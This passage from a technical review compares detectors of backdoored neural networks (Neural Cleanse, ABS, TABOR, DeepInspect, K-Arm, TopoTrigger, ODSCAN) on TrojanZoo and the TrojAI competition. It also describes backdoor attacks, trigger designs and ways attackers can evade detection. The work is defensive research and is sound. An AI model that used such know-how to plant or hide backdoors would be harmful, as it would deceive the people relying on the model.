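Other researchers use "black-box" and "white-box" inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues still call DeepInspect black-box but class Neural Cleanse and ABS as white-box. The white-box label makes sense for ABS, which reads and overwrites the activations of individual neurons. But the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) says Neural Cleanse needs the weights because it uses gradient descent, and DeepInspect uses gradient descent too. *TRIGS* (2023), a paper on another detector, describes DeepInspect as needing the trained model but no clean data, and credits later work with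 extending the idea to models that the user can only query.

B3D, the detector that Dong and colleagues designed, shows what a search without gradients involves. It keeps the Neural Cleanse objective, but instead of adjusting one mask, it stores for each pixel the probability q that the pixel belongs to the mask. At each step it draws k random masks, stamps them on the pictures, submits the pictures to the model and calculates the loss F for each mask. The estimated gradient for a pixel is

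(1/k) · Σ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − q)

where mⱼ is 1 if the j-th mask includes the pixel and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose q is 0.3. A mask that includes the pixel contributes 1.4 times its loss, and one that leaves it out contributes −0.6 times its loss. Since 30% of the masks include the pixel, the average is 0.42 times the difference between the mean losses with and without it. If including the pixel lowers the loss, the estimate is negative and gradient descent raises q. B3D finds the colours in a similar way, by adding random noise to them. With 50 samples for the mask and 50 for the colours, every step takes 100 evaluations of the loss for each label.

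Dong and colleagues tested B3D on 572 models with and without backdoors. It classified 97.5% correctly on CIFAR-10, 100% on traffic signs and 96.0% on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Neural Cleanse, which had access to the gradients, reached 95.0%, 100% and 96.0%. A version of B3D that used synthetic pictures reached 97.5%, 100% and 95.5%. On ImageNet, however, random noise made poor starting pictures, so Dong and colleagues took them from BigGAN, an image generator trained on real photographs. They didn't compare B3D with DeepInspect. The triggers they tested were small, at most 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 15×15 on ImageNet.

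B3D still needs the model's probabilities, which some online services don't reveal. *AEVA* (2021) needs only the final label for each picture and estimates the gradients from those labels, but it requires 40 clean pictures per class. DeepInspect removed the need for clean data, but it requires the model file, so a customer who can only send pictures to an online service can't run it as described.

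## Independent tests on shared image benchmarks: TrojanZoo and later comparisons

The ABS, TABOR and DeepInspect papers each compared a new detector with Neural Cleanse, using their own choice of attacks, trigger sizes and Neural Cleanse settings. Those choices affected the results. The ABS paper tested Neural Cleanse on triggers near its size limit, and the DeepInspect paper ran it on reconstructed images. To rank the detectors, someone else has to train one set of backdoored models and run every detector on it.

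Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested all four detectors on shared image benchmarks using *TrojanZoo*, their open-source collection of attacks and defences for image classifiers. The final paper appeared at the security conference EuroS&P in 2022.

### The models and attacks

The final version of TrojanZoo contains eight attacks and 14 defences, 12 of which Pang and colleagues tested. Five of the 12 inspect a finished model: Neural Cleanse, ABS, TABOR, DeepInspect and NeuronInspect. NeuronInspect looks for oddities in heat maps of the pixels that influenced each answer. The images come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), German traffic signs, ten classes of ImageNet and the faces of 20 people. Most of the networks are ResNet-18. Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each attack and setting, and report averages.

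The usual trigger is a 3×3 patch, which covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 picture. Pang and colleagues can also make it partly transparent. Inside the patch, each pixel becomes

α·x + (1 − α)·p

where x is the original colour, p is the trigger's colour and α is the transparency. At α = 0 the patch hides the picture completely, and at α = 0.8 it contributes only a fifth of the colour. The formula in the paper has the two weights the other way round, but that can't be what the program does, since the attacks get weaker as α rises.

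The detectors give each label a score, such as the size of the recovered mask. Pang and colleagues use the MAD outlier test to convert the target label's score into an anomaly index, with the same cut-off of 2 as Neural Cleanse.

### Which versions of the detectors TrojanZoo runs

TrojanZoo uses the version of TABOR from the 2019 preprint, since its settings list all six weights of the four penalties. But it sets λ₅ to zero, which turns off the penalty on triggers that hide the main object. The software's documentation, trojanvision's *model_inspection*, gives the same six values. It describes how Neural Cleanse adjusts its mask penalty during the search but mentions no such adjustment for TABOR, although the original method adjusts its weights.

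Pang and colleagues also describe TABOR as looking for an abnormally small change to the picture, so they probably judged it by mask size rather than by its own five-term score. TrojanZoo therefore seems to test TABOR's search without that score, a later form of which had helped Guo and colleagues most.

TrojanZoo's version of DeepInspect also differs from the original. In the current documentation, the weight on the adversarial loss is zero. The settings include a "sample dataset ratio" of 0.1, and the TrojanZoo paper doesn't mention model inversion, so the generator seems to train on a tenth of the real pictures instead of reconstructed ones. The anomaly index uses the ordinary MAD test, not the one-sided test Chen and colleagues used.

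For ABS, the paper doesn't explain which score it compares across labels. Liu and colleagues scored whole models, by their highest REASR.

### Scores for each attack

The table gives the average anomaly index of the target label. ABS has no value for the last attack because Pang and colleagues could not apply it there.

| Attack | What distinguishes it | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS | DeepInspect |
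|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed trigger | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.02 | 0.54 |
| TrojanNN | Colours chosen to excite certain neurons | 2.69 | 2.49 | 4.16 | 0.46 |
| Reflection Backdoor | Trigger resembles a reflection of another picture | 2.48 | 2.32 | 4.10 | 0.39 |
| Targeted Backdoor | Trigger works in any position | 2.44 | 2.15 | 15.55 | 0.29 |
| Latent Backdoor | Designed to survive later retraining | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.88 | 0.21 |
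| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | Triggered and clean pictures look alike inside the network | 2.67 | 2.44 | 8.45 | 0.76 |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | Attacker optimises trigger and network together | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.15 | 0.26 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | Attacker adds a separate module to the network | 0.04 | 0.89 | – | 0.01 |

ABS averaged above 2 for all seven attacks it could handle. Neural Cleanse and TABOR did so for six of the eight attacks, and DeepInspect for none. Pang and colleagues attribute ABS's high scores to the way it picks out suspicious neurons.

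A detector can average above 2 and still miss some of the ten models. For the Latent Backdoor, Neural Cleanse averaged 2.12, and the paper gives a spread of ±0.20. If that is a standard deviation and the scores follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of models would score below 2 and be missed. TABOR averaged 2.01 with a spread of ±0.63, so on the same assumptions it would miss about half.

The table has no figures for clean models, although its caption mentions them and Pang and colleagues explain that they would measure false alarms by taking the highest index in a clean model. Without those figures, nobody can tell how many false alarms would come with ABS's high scores of 8.45 and 15.55.

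Neural Cleanse and TABOR differ by less than 0.3 on every attack except the last, where both fail. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues later found a similar near-tie in *Universal Soldier*, but the two results aren't fully independent because both studies used the same software. If Xu, Ersoy and colleagues kept its default settings, they also ran TABOR with the same penalty switched off.

The two attacks that Neural Cleanse missed work very differently. Input-Model Co-optimization adjusts the trigger and the weights together, so the attacker needs to distort the network less. The Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor adds a module to the unchanged network, and the module overrides the network's output when it detects the trigger. The module needs an almost exact match, which probably gives gradient descent little signal. A user who knows what the architecture should look like could find the extra module without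 searching for a trigger.

DeepInspect's result is the most surprising, since it missed even the simple BadNets triggers that it had detected in its designers' tests. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* had already judged it worse at detection than Neural Cleanse and attributed this to the lack of training data. That explanation doesn't apply here if TrojanZoo gave the generator real pictures. Changes to the method may be responsible, and the one-sided outlier test could explain part of the gap.

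NeuronInspect also did badly, with scores between 0.41 and 1.28. But *NeuronInspect* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reports a test on traffic signs in which it scored 2.24 and Neural Cleanse scored 1.44. Both newer methods beat Neural Cleanse in their designers' tests but lost to it in TrojanZoo. Either the designers' tests favored the newer methods or the TrojanZoo programs don't reproduce them well, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

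Some of the running times also differ from earlier reports. Neural Cleanse took about 1,800 seconds per model, ABS 1,900, TABOR 4,200 and DeepInspect 410. TABOR's time agrees with Guo and colleagues, who found it two to three times slower than Neural Cleanse. But ABS was about twice as fast as Neural Cleanse on most CIFAR-10 networks in its own paper, and DeepInspect had earlier been slower than Neural Cleanse on the ten MNIST digits. Skipping model inversion would explain at least some of DeepInspect's speedup.

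### Recovering the trigger

Pang and colleagues also compared the recovered masks with the planted one, which has nine pixels. The table gives the size of each recovered mask and its overlap with the planted trigger, defined as the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. It omits the Targeted Backdoor, whose trigger has no fixed position, and the Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, where the masks from Neural Cleanse and TABOR did not overlap the planted trigger.

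| Attack | Neural Cleanse, size | Overlap | TABOR, size | Overlap | ABS, size | Overlap | DeepInspect, size | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.98 | 0.55 | 5.63 | 0.70 | 17.74 | 0.42 | 9.65 | 0.25 |
| TrojanNN | 4.65 | 0.70 | 4.47 | 0.42 | 17.91 | 0.55 | 6.88 | 0.17 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 2.64 | 0.89 | 3.03 | 0.70 | 17.60 | 0.70 | 4.77 | 0.30 |
| Latent Backdoor | 7.52 | 0.21 | 7.65 | 0.21 | 17.29 | 0.42 | 20.17 | 0.21 |
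| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 5.84 | 0.42 | 5.65 | 0.42 | 17.46 | 0.31 | 10.21 | 0.30 |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | 8.63 | 0.13 | 8.69 | 0.13 | 17.67 | 0.31 | 12.78 | 0.25 |

ABS's masks are all about the same size because its settings penalize size lightly until the mask reaches 16 pixels and a hundred times more heavily after that. The search therefore expands each mask to about that limit, so the mask's size doesn't indicate the size of the planted trigger.

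The overlap figures don't follow the paper's definition, which counts every pixel with a value above zero. ABS's mask for the Reflection Backdoor has a total of 17.60, so it must contain at least 18 nonzero pixels. Even if it covered the whole nine-pixel trigger, the overlap would be at most 9/18 = 0.50, but the table gives 0.70. All the figures for Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS are consistent with comparing the nine planted pixels with exactly eight recovered ones. Eight shared pixels give 8/9 = 0.89, seven give 7/10 = 0.70 and six give 6/11 = 0.55. The program probably kept only the eight strongest pixels of each mask. Averages over ten models would rarely match these fractions, so each figure may come from a single model.

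The differences between Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS are small. On BadNets, TABOR placed seven of its eight strongest pixels on the trigger, Neural Cleanse six and ABS five. Pang and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse and TABOR recover triggers better than ABS, and suggest that ABS does worse when a trigger involves several neurons because it relies on the most abnormal one. But ABS did better on the Latent Backdoor and Input-Model Co-optimization attacks. The average overlap across the six attacks is 0.48 for Neural Cleanse, 0.45 for ABS, 0.43 for TABOR and 0.25 for DeepInspect.

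The attacks a method detects best aren't always the ones whose triggers it recovers best. ABS had its highest index on the Targeted Backdoor, where overlap has no meaning, and its second highest on Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, where only four of its eight strongest pixels lay on the trigger. Neural Cleanse recovered the Reflection Backdoor trigger almost perfectly but had a higher index on three other attacks.

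### Larger and fainter triggers

Trigger size had little effect on attack success. Enlarging the trigger from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the success rate of most attacks by less than ten percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 a single opaque pixel was enough for success rates between 77.7% and 100%. Transparency (α) had a much larger effect, and most attacks weakened sharply once it passed 0.6. At α = 0.8, the 3×3 BadNets trigger still worked on 72.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but the Targeted Backdoor worked on only 11.5%, about the rate of random guessing among ten labels. On ImageNet, only Input-Model Co-optimization still worked with a 7×7 trigger at the same transparency, with a success rate of 96.6%.

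Tests of detectors on faint triggers are complicated by the fact that a detector that judges a model clean hasn't missed much if the planted trigger hardly works. Pang and colleagues ran the detectors on 3×3 and 6×6 triggers at α = 0 and α = 0.8, but they present the results only as a chart, without numbers or discussion. Even the 6×6 trigger covers only 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and Neural Cleanse detected triggers of that size in the tests by Liu and colleagues. TrojanZoo therefore doesn't test the large triggers that ABS and DeepInspect were supposed to handle better.

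When Pang and colleagues scattered the trigger's nine pixels at random instead of putting them in a square, the success rate of BadNets rose from 72.4% to 97.6%. An attacker who cares mainly about success therefore has a reason to use scattered triggers, which TABOR penalises. TrojanZoo gives no detection scores for them.

Pang and colleagues also found that most of the defences can fail against an attacker who trains the model with that defence in mind.

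### Two detectors disagree about a repaired model

The December 2020 preprint contains an experiment that the final paper leaves out. Pang and colleagues repaired backdoored models with the retraining method from the Neural Cleanse paper, once using the planted trigger and once using the one Neural Cleanse had recovered. After the repair, Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in either case, while ABS found a working trigger for all ten labels.

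Before the repair, ABS needed a mask of about 18 pixels for the target label and about 100 for most other labels. Afterward, masks of about 16 pixels worked for every label, with success rates of roughly 94%. Pang and colleagues conclude that this kind of retraining tends to create new weaknesses.

If the triggers found by ABS work that well, Neural Cleanse passed the models because its search failed. After the repair, its recovered triggers succeeded only about 10% of the time, even with masks of around 40 pixels. An index below 2 can therefore mean that the search found nothing useful for any label. The experiment needs some caution, however, because the preprint reports that before the repair, Neural Cleanse's mask size was exactly 16.00 for every label. Mask size alone could not have singled out the target, so Neural Cleanse was not working in its normal way.

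### Why the published scores disagree

Results differ widely between later comparisons of the detectors. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) introduces the detector TRODO and compares it with Neural Cleanse, ABS and TABOR, among others. The table shows that paper's results alongside those of two earlier tests of small patch triggers, one by Dong and colleagues and one by Xu, Ersoy and colleagues. Each figure is the share of clean and backdoored models that the detector classified correctly. The figures for Xu, Ersoy and colleagues are calculated from their counts, with both CIFAR-10 networks combined.

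| Detector and pictures | Dong and colleagues | Xu, Ersoy and colleagues | TRODO comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, MNIST | – | 98.7% | 54.3% |
| Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 95.9% | 53.2% |
| Neural Cleanse, GTSRB | 100% | 93.3% | 62.8% |
| TABOR, MNIST | – | 99.3% | 60.5% |
| TABOR, CIFAR-10 | – | 95.4% | 56.3% |
| TABOR, GTSRB | – | 95.6% | 69.0% |
| ABS, MNIST | – | – | 67.5% |
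| ABS, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 64.1% |
| ABS, GTSRB | – | – | 71.2% |

Across the five datasets in the TRODO comparison, which also include CIFAR-100 and the PubFig faces, ABS averaged 63.1%, TABOR 60.2% and Neural Cleanse 55.0%. Random guessing would score 50% if half the models were clean. TRODO averaged 90.7%, but its designers ran the test, so this result has the same weakness as those in the original ABS, TABOR and DeepInspect papers.

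The choice of attacks probably explains most of the gap. In the *MM-BD* tests, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor of one kind but only a third of another under the same detection rule, so an average over many attacks depends heavily on which ones are included. Neural Cleanse and TABOR work particularly well on small solid patches.

The results for ABS also conflict. TrojanZoo used 1% poisoned data for BadNets, and ABS gave the target label an index of 3.02, while Qiu and colleagues found that ABS missed backdoors planted with 11% poisoned data. Qiu and colleagues suspected that light poisoning was the cause, but it can't be the whole explanation because TrojanZoo's was lighter. The code and threshold also differed. Qiu and colleagues ran the released program, which has a fixed cut-off of 88% for the trigger's success rate, whereas TrojanZoo has its own version and compares each label with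 the others. A recovered trigger with a success rate of 80% would fail the fixed cut-off but could still stand out from the other labels.

TrojanZoo's version of ABS has also changed. The paper gives a size penalty between 0.1 and 100, depending on the mask, while the current documentation gives a default of 500. Two groups that report using "ABS in TrojanZoo" may therefore have run different versions.

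Qiu and colleagues rate Neural Cleanse as the more robust of the two, but they found that it fails in two situations. In experiments, it was ineffective on very deep networks such as ResNet-101. They also proved that it can't work on a model with only two labels. The median of two mask sizes is halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Each label then has an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, even if one mask has five pixels and the other 5,000.

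Estimates of false alarms vary as much as detection rates. Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms on the 65 clean CIFAR-10 models of Xu, Ersoy and colleagues. When *SecurityNet* (2023) ran it on models published by others, it flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Nobody had certified these models as clean, so the researchers looked at the recovered patterns to decide whether the alarms were false. One pattern for the "bird" label showed the outline of a bird, which suggests a natural trigger. Differences in settings could also produce a gap of this size, as Liu and colleagues had found when they adjusted Neural Cleanse for the ABS paper.

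Accuracy can also mislead. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) compares a new method with three classic trigger-recovery methods and notes that most detectors have high accuracy but often a low detection rate. This happens when accuracy is counted over labels rather than models. If a traffic-sign model has 43 labels and the backdoor targets one of them, a detector that flags nothing is right about the other 42, so it misses the backdoor but has an accuracy of 97.7%.

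### The search that the detectors share

In the 2022 paper on trigger inversion, Tao tested Neural Cleanse but neither ABS nor TABOR. The results still matter for both, because they combine a mask and a pattern in the same way as Neural Cleanse. The stamped picture depends on the product of the two, so changing one alters the effect of the other, which creates many local minima. The search also tends to leave faint values in the mask. On a CIFAR-10 network, Tao used Neural Cleanse to search for a natural trigger that would make the network classify planes as dogs. The trigger it found changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and succeeded 66% of the time.

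Tao's alternative removes the mask and gives each pixel one variable for brightening and another for darkening. Both pass through a curve that flattens out at no change and at the maximum change, which encourages the search to leave most pixels alone and change a few strongly. For the planes, the resulting trigger changed 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time. A trigger of 822 pixels made an ImageNet network classify turtles as kangaroos 70% of the time, compared with about 27,000 pixels and 28% for Neural Cleanse.

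The masks that Neural Cleanse finds for labels without a backdoor can thus be far larger than necessary. This may help detection, which depends on those masks being larger than the target label's mask. A better search would shrink both, so smaller triggers alone don't guarantee fewer mistakes.

### Which detectors researchers still use

Neural Cleanse remains the standard baseline, and *CLIP-Inspector* and *Checkerboard* both tested it in 2026. The TRODO researchers still ran ABS and TABOR for comparison in 2025. DeepInspect seems to have had far fewer outside tests, and its poor result in TrojanZoo comes from a version different from the one Chen and colleagues described.

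## The detectors and their successors in the TrojAI competition

Through the TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) programme, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, paid several teams to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the detectors on models the teams had never seen. Work began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

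### Rounds and hidden models

In most rounds, the testers trained hundreds of models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into three sets. The second round had 1,104 training models, 144 test models and 144 holdout models. The teams received the training models and were told which ones had backdoors, while NIST kept the other two sets. Each team sent NIST a program, which ran on the test models without an internet connection and returned the probability that each one contained a backdoor. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, so they could slowly tune a program to the test set without seeing it. The holdout set let NIST check for this.

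Over the whole programme, the testers produced 19,264 models. The first four rounds, from June 2020 to February 2021, used image classifiers. Later rounds added text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware classifiers and large language models.

The early images showed an artificial traffic sign pasted onto a street scene. Some triggers were coloured polygons and others were photo filters. Many triggers worked on only one class of sign, because the testers also put the trigger on other signs and kept the correct labels, which taught the network to ignore it there. Some triggers worked only in one part of the sign or in one colour, and a model could contain up to four triggers.

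Triggers that work only on pictures of one class are hard for ABS and Neural Cleanse to detect, because both methods assume that a trigger works on pictures of every class. To find them, a detector may have to search every pair of source and target classes.

The testers also tried to make the models resist adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to fool a trained network. From the outside, these changes are hard to distinguish from triggers, and false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

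### Two ways of scoring a detector

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model a probability p of being backdoored, its penalty is

−log(p) for a backdoored model

−log(1 − p) for a clean model

and the score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. To beat one of the earlier rounds, a team had to halve that, to 0.345.

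The second measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of backdoored models detected against the share of clean models wrongly reported as backdoored, for every possible cut-off score. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Two hypothetical detectors show how the measures can conflict:

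| Model | Probability from detector A | Probability from detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Backdoored | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Detector A ranks one clean model above a backdoored one, so it orders three of the four pairs correctly. Detector B orders all four correctly, but its cross-entropy is worse because its probabilities are all close to 0.5.

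Cross-entropy also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of being backdoored adds a loss of 6.9, as much as ten answers of 0.5 together. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent much time adjusting their numbers rather than improving their detectors. TrojAI eventually made AUC its main measure, but a user can't learn from AUC where to set the cut-off or how many false alarms to expect there.

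### What a hidden test can prevent

Even honest researchers can end up with settings that suit the test if they choose the triggers and know which models are backdoored. The 6% mask cap in the main ABS experiment is an example.

TrojAI's fourth round shows that a detector's performance on the training models can be misleading. After a poor first attempt, a team led by Purdue University submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models but badly on the hidden ones. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. In the submissions they examined, Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set, since scores on it were not much better than on the holdout set.

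Hidden models give less protection against specialisation, because the testers made them the same way as the training models. The third-round detectors of one team, ARM-UCSD, performed poorly when Reese and colleagues ran them on models from the second and fourth rounds. SRI International's fourth-round detectors also performed poorly on models from the two earlier rounds. The Purdue team's detectors did better on models from other rounds. Someone who has downloaded a single network from the internet is in a harder position than any of these teams, because they have no labelled collection of similar models to learn from.

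### ABS with a second objective

ABS entered the competition in a modified form. The original search looks for a trigger that excites one suspicious neuron and leaves its neighbours alone. In the code for rounds 1 to 4, Liu and colleagues also reward the search for raising the target label's logit, the raw output that the network converts into a probability. In the notation of the original cost function, this amounts to subtracting another term,

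w₅·Z_t(x′)

where Z_t is the target label's output for the stamped picture x′ and w₅ is a weight.

The extra term changes what the search can learn from each pixel. When the only goal is to excite neuron α, a pixel matters if changing it raises α. The effect of a pixel on the target's output is a sum over all the neurons in the layer:

(effect of the pixel on the neuron) × (effect of the neuron on the output)

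The search can now use a pixel that works mainly through some other neuron. It can also detect when α has passed the peak of its curve and the target's output is falling. The new term may conflict with the older one that keeps the neighbouring neurons from changing, so their relative weights matter.

This suggests that exciting one neuron was not a reliable enough guide on TrojAI's models. Qiu and colleagues had suspected something similar when ABS missed lightly poisoned models. But the change doesn't show that compromised neurons are a bad place to start, since the competition version still uses them. Liu and colleagues describe the new term only as an example of changes that improve performance, and they don't compare scores with and without it.

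Natural triggers were a second problem. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray, a filter that compares a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes, improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%. ABS must therefore have made many mistakes that a better search alone would not have fixed.

### K-Arm: searching the promising labels first

Neural Cleanse uses as much computation on an unpromising label as on the true target. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) addresses this with a method from the bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of K slot machine arms to pull. Each label is an arm, and pulling it means running the trigger search for that label a little further.

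K-Arm repeats four steps:

1. It gives each label a score that depends on how small its trigger is and how fast the trigger has been shrinking.
2. It picks a label, usually one with a good score but sometimes another at random.
3. It continues the search for that label for a short time.
4. It updates the label's score.

The rate of shrinking matters because the true target's trigger can start out larger than those of other labels. Suppose the trigger for "stop" has reached 200 pixels and is no longer shrinking, while the trigger for "yield" is at 600 pixels but shrank by 150 in its last turn. Neural Cleanse's early-stopping shortcut would favour "stop", whereas K-Arm takes into account the progress on "yield". Reese and colleagues show a TrojAI model in which the target's trigger was larger than those of many other labels until the fifth round of the search, then became the smallest. In another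 model, it was the smallest after the first round. K-Arm's random choices give it a chance to return to a label it has neglected.

K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. It improved accuracy only slightly, as one would expect from a method that mainly changes the order of the search. A natural trigger can also be small and shrink quickly, in which case K-Arm will spend its time on the wrong label.

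### Penalising triggers made of separate pieces

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the search itself in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*. They point out that the number of possible triggers is enormous, so their method, TopoTrigger, narrows the search by favoring masks made of one connected piece.

Counting the pieces directly would not help gradient descent, because the count jumps from one whole number to another. TopoTrigger instead uses persistent homology, a technique that measures how distinct the pieces are. It works as if the mask were a flooded landscape in which each pixel's value is its height. As the water drains, each peak appears as an island, and two islands merge when the water falls to the pass between them. The longer an island stays separate, the more it counts as a distinct piece.

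In a row of three pixels with the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the first island appears at 0.9 and the second at 0.8, and they merge at 0.2. The second island therefore lasts while the threshold drops by 0.6. The search can reduce a penalty on that number by raising the middle pixel, which joins the islands, or by lowering the third, which removes one of them. Both changes are gradual, so gradient descent can make them.

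TABOR's smoothness penalty has a related aim but measures the length of the mask's edges. A line of 16 pixels in the middle of a picture has 34 edges, while two separate blocks of 2×4 pixels have only 24 in total. TABOR's penalty is therefore lower for the two blocks, while a topological penalty is lower for the line. The topological penalty should help with TrojAI's irregular polygons, which are always in one piece but may have long, jagged outlines.

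The method also uses a diversity penalty, which produces several candidate triggers by making each new search avoid those already found. A small neural network then replaces the outlier test in Neural Cleanse. It classifies the model from the candidates' shape, colour and number of pieces, and from how well they change the predicted label.

Reese and colleagues report that TopoTrigger clearly outperformed other published methods on models from rounds 1 and 4, and that the topological and diversity penalties both contributed. However, TopoTrigger relies on a classifier to decide whether a model is backdoored, and that classifier was trained on models already labelled as clean or backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models, so a user without such a collection can't expect the same results.

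### Scores in the image rounds

The table shows the AUC that three teams achieved with trigger recovery in the first four rounds, with cross-entropy in brackets. Purdue University developed ABS and K-Arm, and SRI worked on the topological prior.

| Round | Test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| 2, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
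| 3, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| 4, February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |

Purdue kept its AUC at about 0.9 as the triggers became more difficult. A result from the second round shows why the testers wanted both AUC and cross-entropy. Indiana's detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was nine times worse than that of answering 0.5 every time.

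Small differences between scores in the table mean little, because with 144 test models, half of them backdoored, an AUC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.025. Reese and colleagues list the scores by team rather than by method, so the table doesn't show how much of Purdue's success came from ABS, K-Arm or something else.

*TAD* reports a similar figure with a much simpler method. Zhang, Chen and Koushanfar (2021) first studied which properties of a polygon trigger matter. Its position made no difference and its shape made little, but its size was important. More than half of random colours also produced a fair number of wrong answers. TAD therefore pastes squares of random colours and various sizes onto the centre of clean pictures, rather than recovering a trigger by gradient descent. It reports a backdoor if one colour changes a picture's label at enough different sizes. If that finds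 nothing, it tries five known photo filters on every pair of classes.

TAD reached an AUC of 0.91 on public TrojAI models and took 7.1 minutes per model. This is weaker evidence than a score on NIST's hidden models, because Zhang and colleagues could study the public models and their triggers while designing the method. They chose the square after looking at about 1,000 possible triggers, and they knew the list of filters. The result still suggests that a detector could do well in the early image rounds without finding the trigger's real shape or position.

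### Object detectors and the ten-minute limit

In August 2022, the tenth round moved to object detectors, which find several objects in a picture and draw a box around each one. A trigger might change the label of one object or make its box disappear. NIST allowed ten minutes to scan each model. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours, 300 times the limit, because an object detector evaluates a very large number of possible boxes.

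Purdue's method, ODSCAN, first uses a few clean pictures to choose the most suspicious pairs of source and target classes. For each pair, it stamps a trigger near the objects and briefly tries to push every box towards the target label. It then continues with only the boxes that responded most strongly. The mask must be a polygon, but the search can change its shape.

ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds per model. On 594 models from two rounds, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six methods adapted from image classification. Some of this advantage comes from restricting triggers to polygons, the shape of TrojAI's patches.

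### Trigger recovery or weight analysis?

Other teams judged models from their weights alone. One approach calculates statistics for every layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and trains a classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. Another picks out up to 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups. Neither approach needs pictures or searches for a trigger.

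Reese and colleagues give results for both kinds of detector in three image rounds. The table shows the best AUC for each, with cross-entropy in brackets.

| Round | Task | Trigger recovery | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 (0.17) | 0.96 (0.26) |
| 11, September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 (0.48) | 0.99 (0.10) |
| 13, February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 (0.28) | 0.75 (0.64) |

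Weight analysis did best when the models resembled one another. If all the models are fine-tuned from the same public network, a detector can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. Round 10 had two network designs and one dataset. Round 13 had three designs and several datasets, and the method that picks out individual weights fell almost to chance, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.56.

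Models trained from different random starting points are also hard to compare, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so weights in the same position can play different roles. Sorting the weights by size within each layer removes the effect of neuron order. On models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. But for the ResNet models of TrojAI's eleventh round, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because their weights were already aligned and sorting discarded useful information.

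Weight analysis is usually faster. In a round with malware classifiers, a detector from the International Computer Science Institute took 613 seconds, or about five seconds per model if that covered the 120 test models. In round 13, though, the same team's detector took 34 hours, or about 11 minutes for each of the 185 test models, which is no faster than ODSCAN.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger recovery was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew larger. The results of round 13 support this conclusion, but those of round 11 don't. Some of the detectors they count as trigger recovery also don't recover a trigger, so their case is weaker than their list of results suggests. The detector for game-playing agents measures how strongly an agent's decisions respond to small changes in its input. One of the two detectors with a perfect score on language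 models measures how well a model has memorised particular pieces of text, and that round had only 12 test models.

Trigger recovery also gives a buyer evidence to show the supplier when a model is flagged, since anyone can test a recovered trigger, while weight analysis produces only a probability. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger recovery to confirm the suspicious ones.

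### Weaker backdoors and evasive attackers

NIST usually accepted a backdoored model only if its trigger worked well, which may have made detection easier. To find out, Reese and colleagues ran existing detectors on rejected models with weaker backdoors. For models that answer questions about a text, the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors had achieved a perfect AUC on the official test models, but their scores on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

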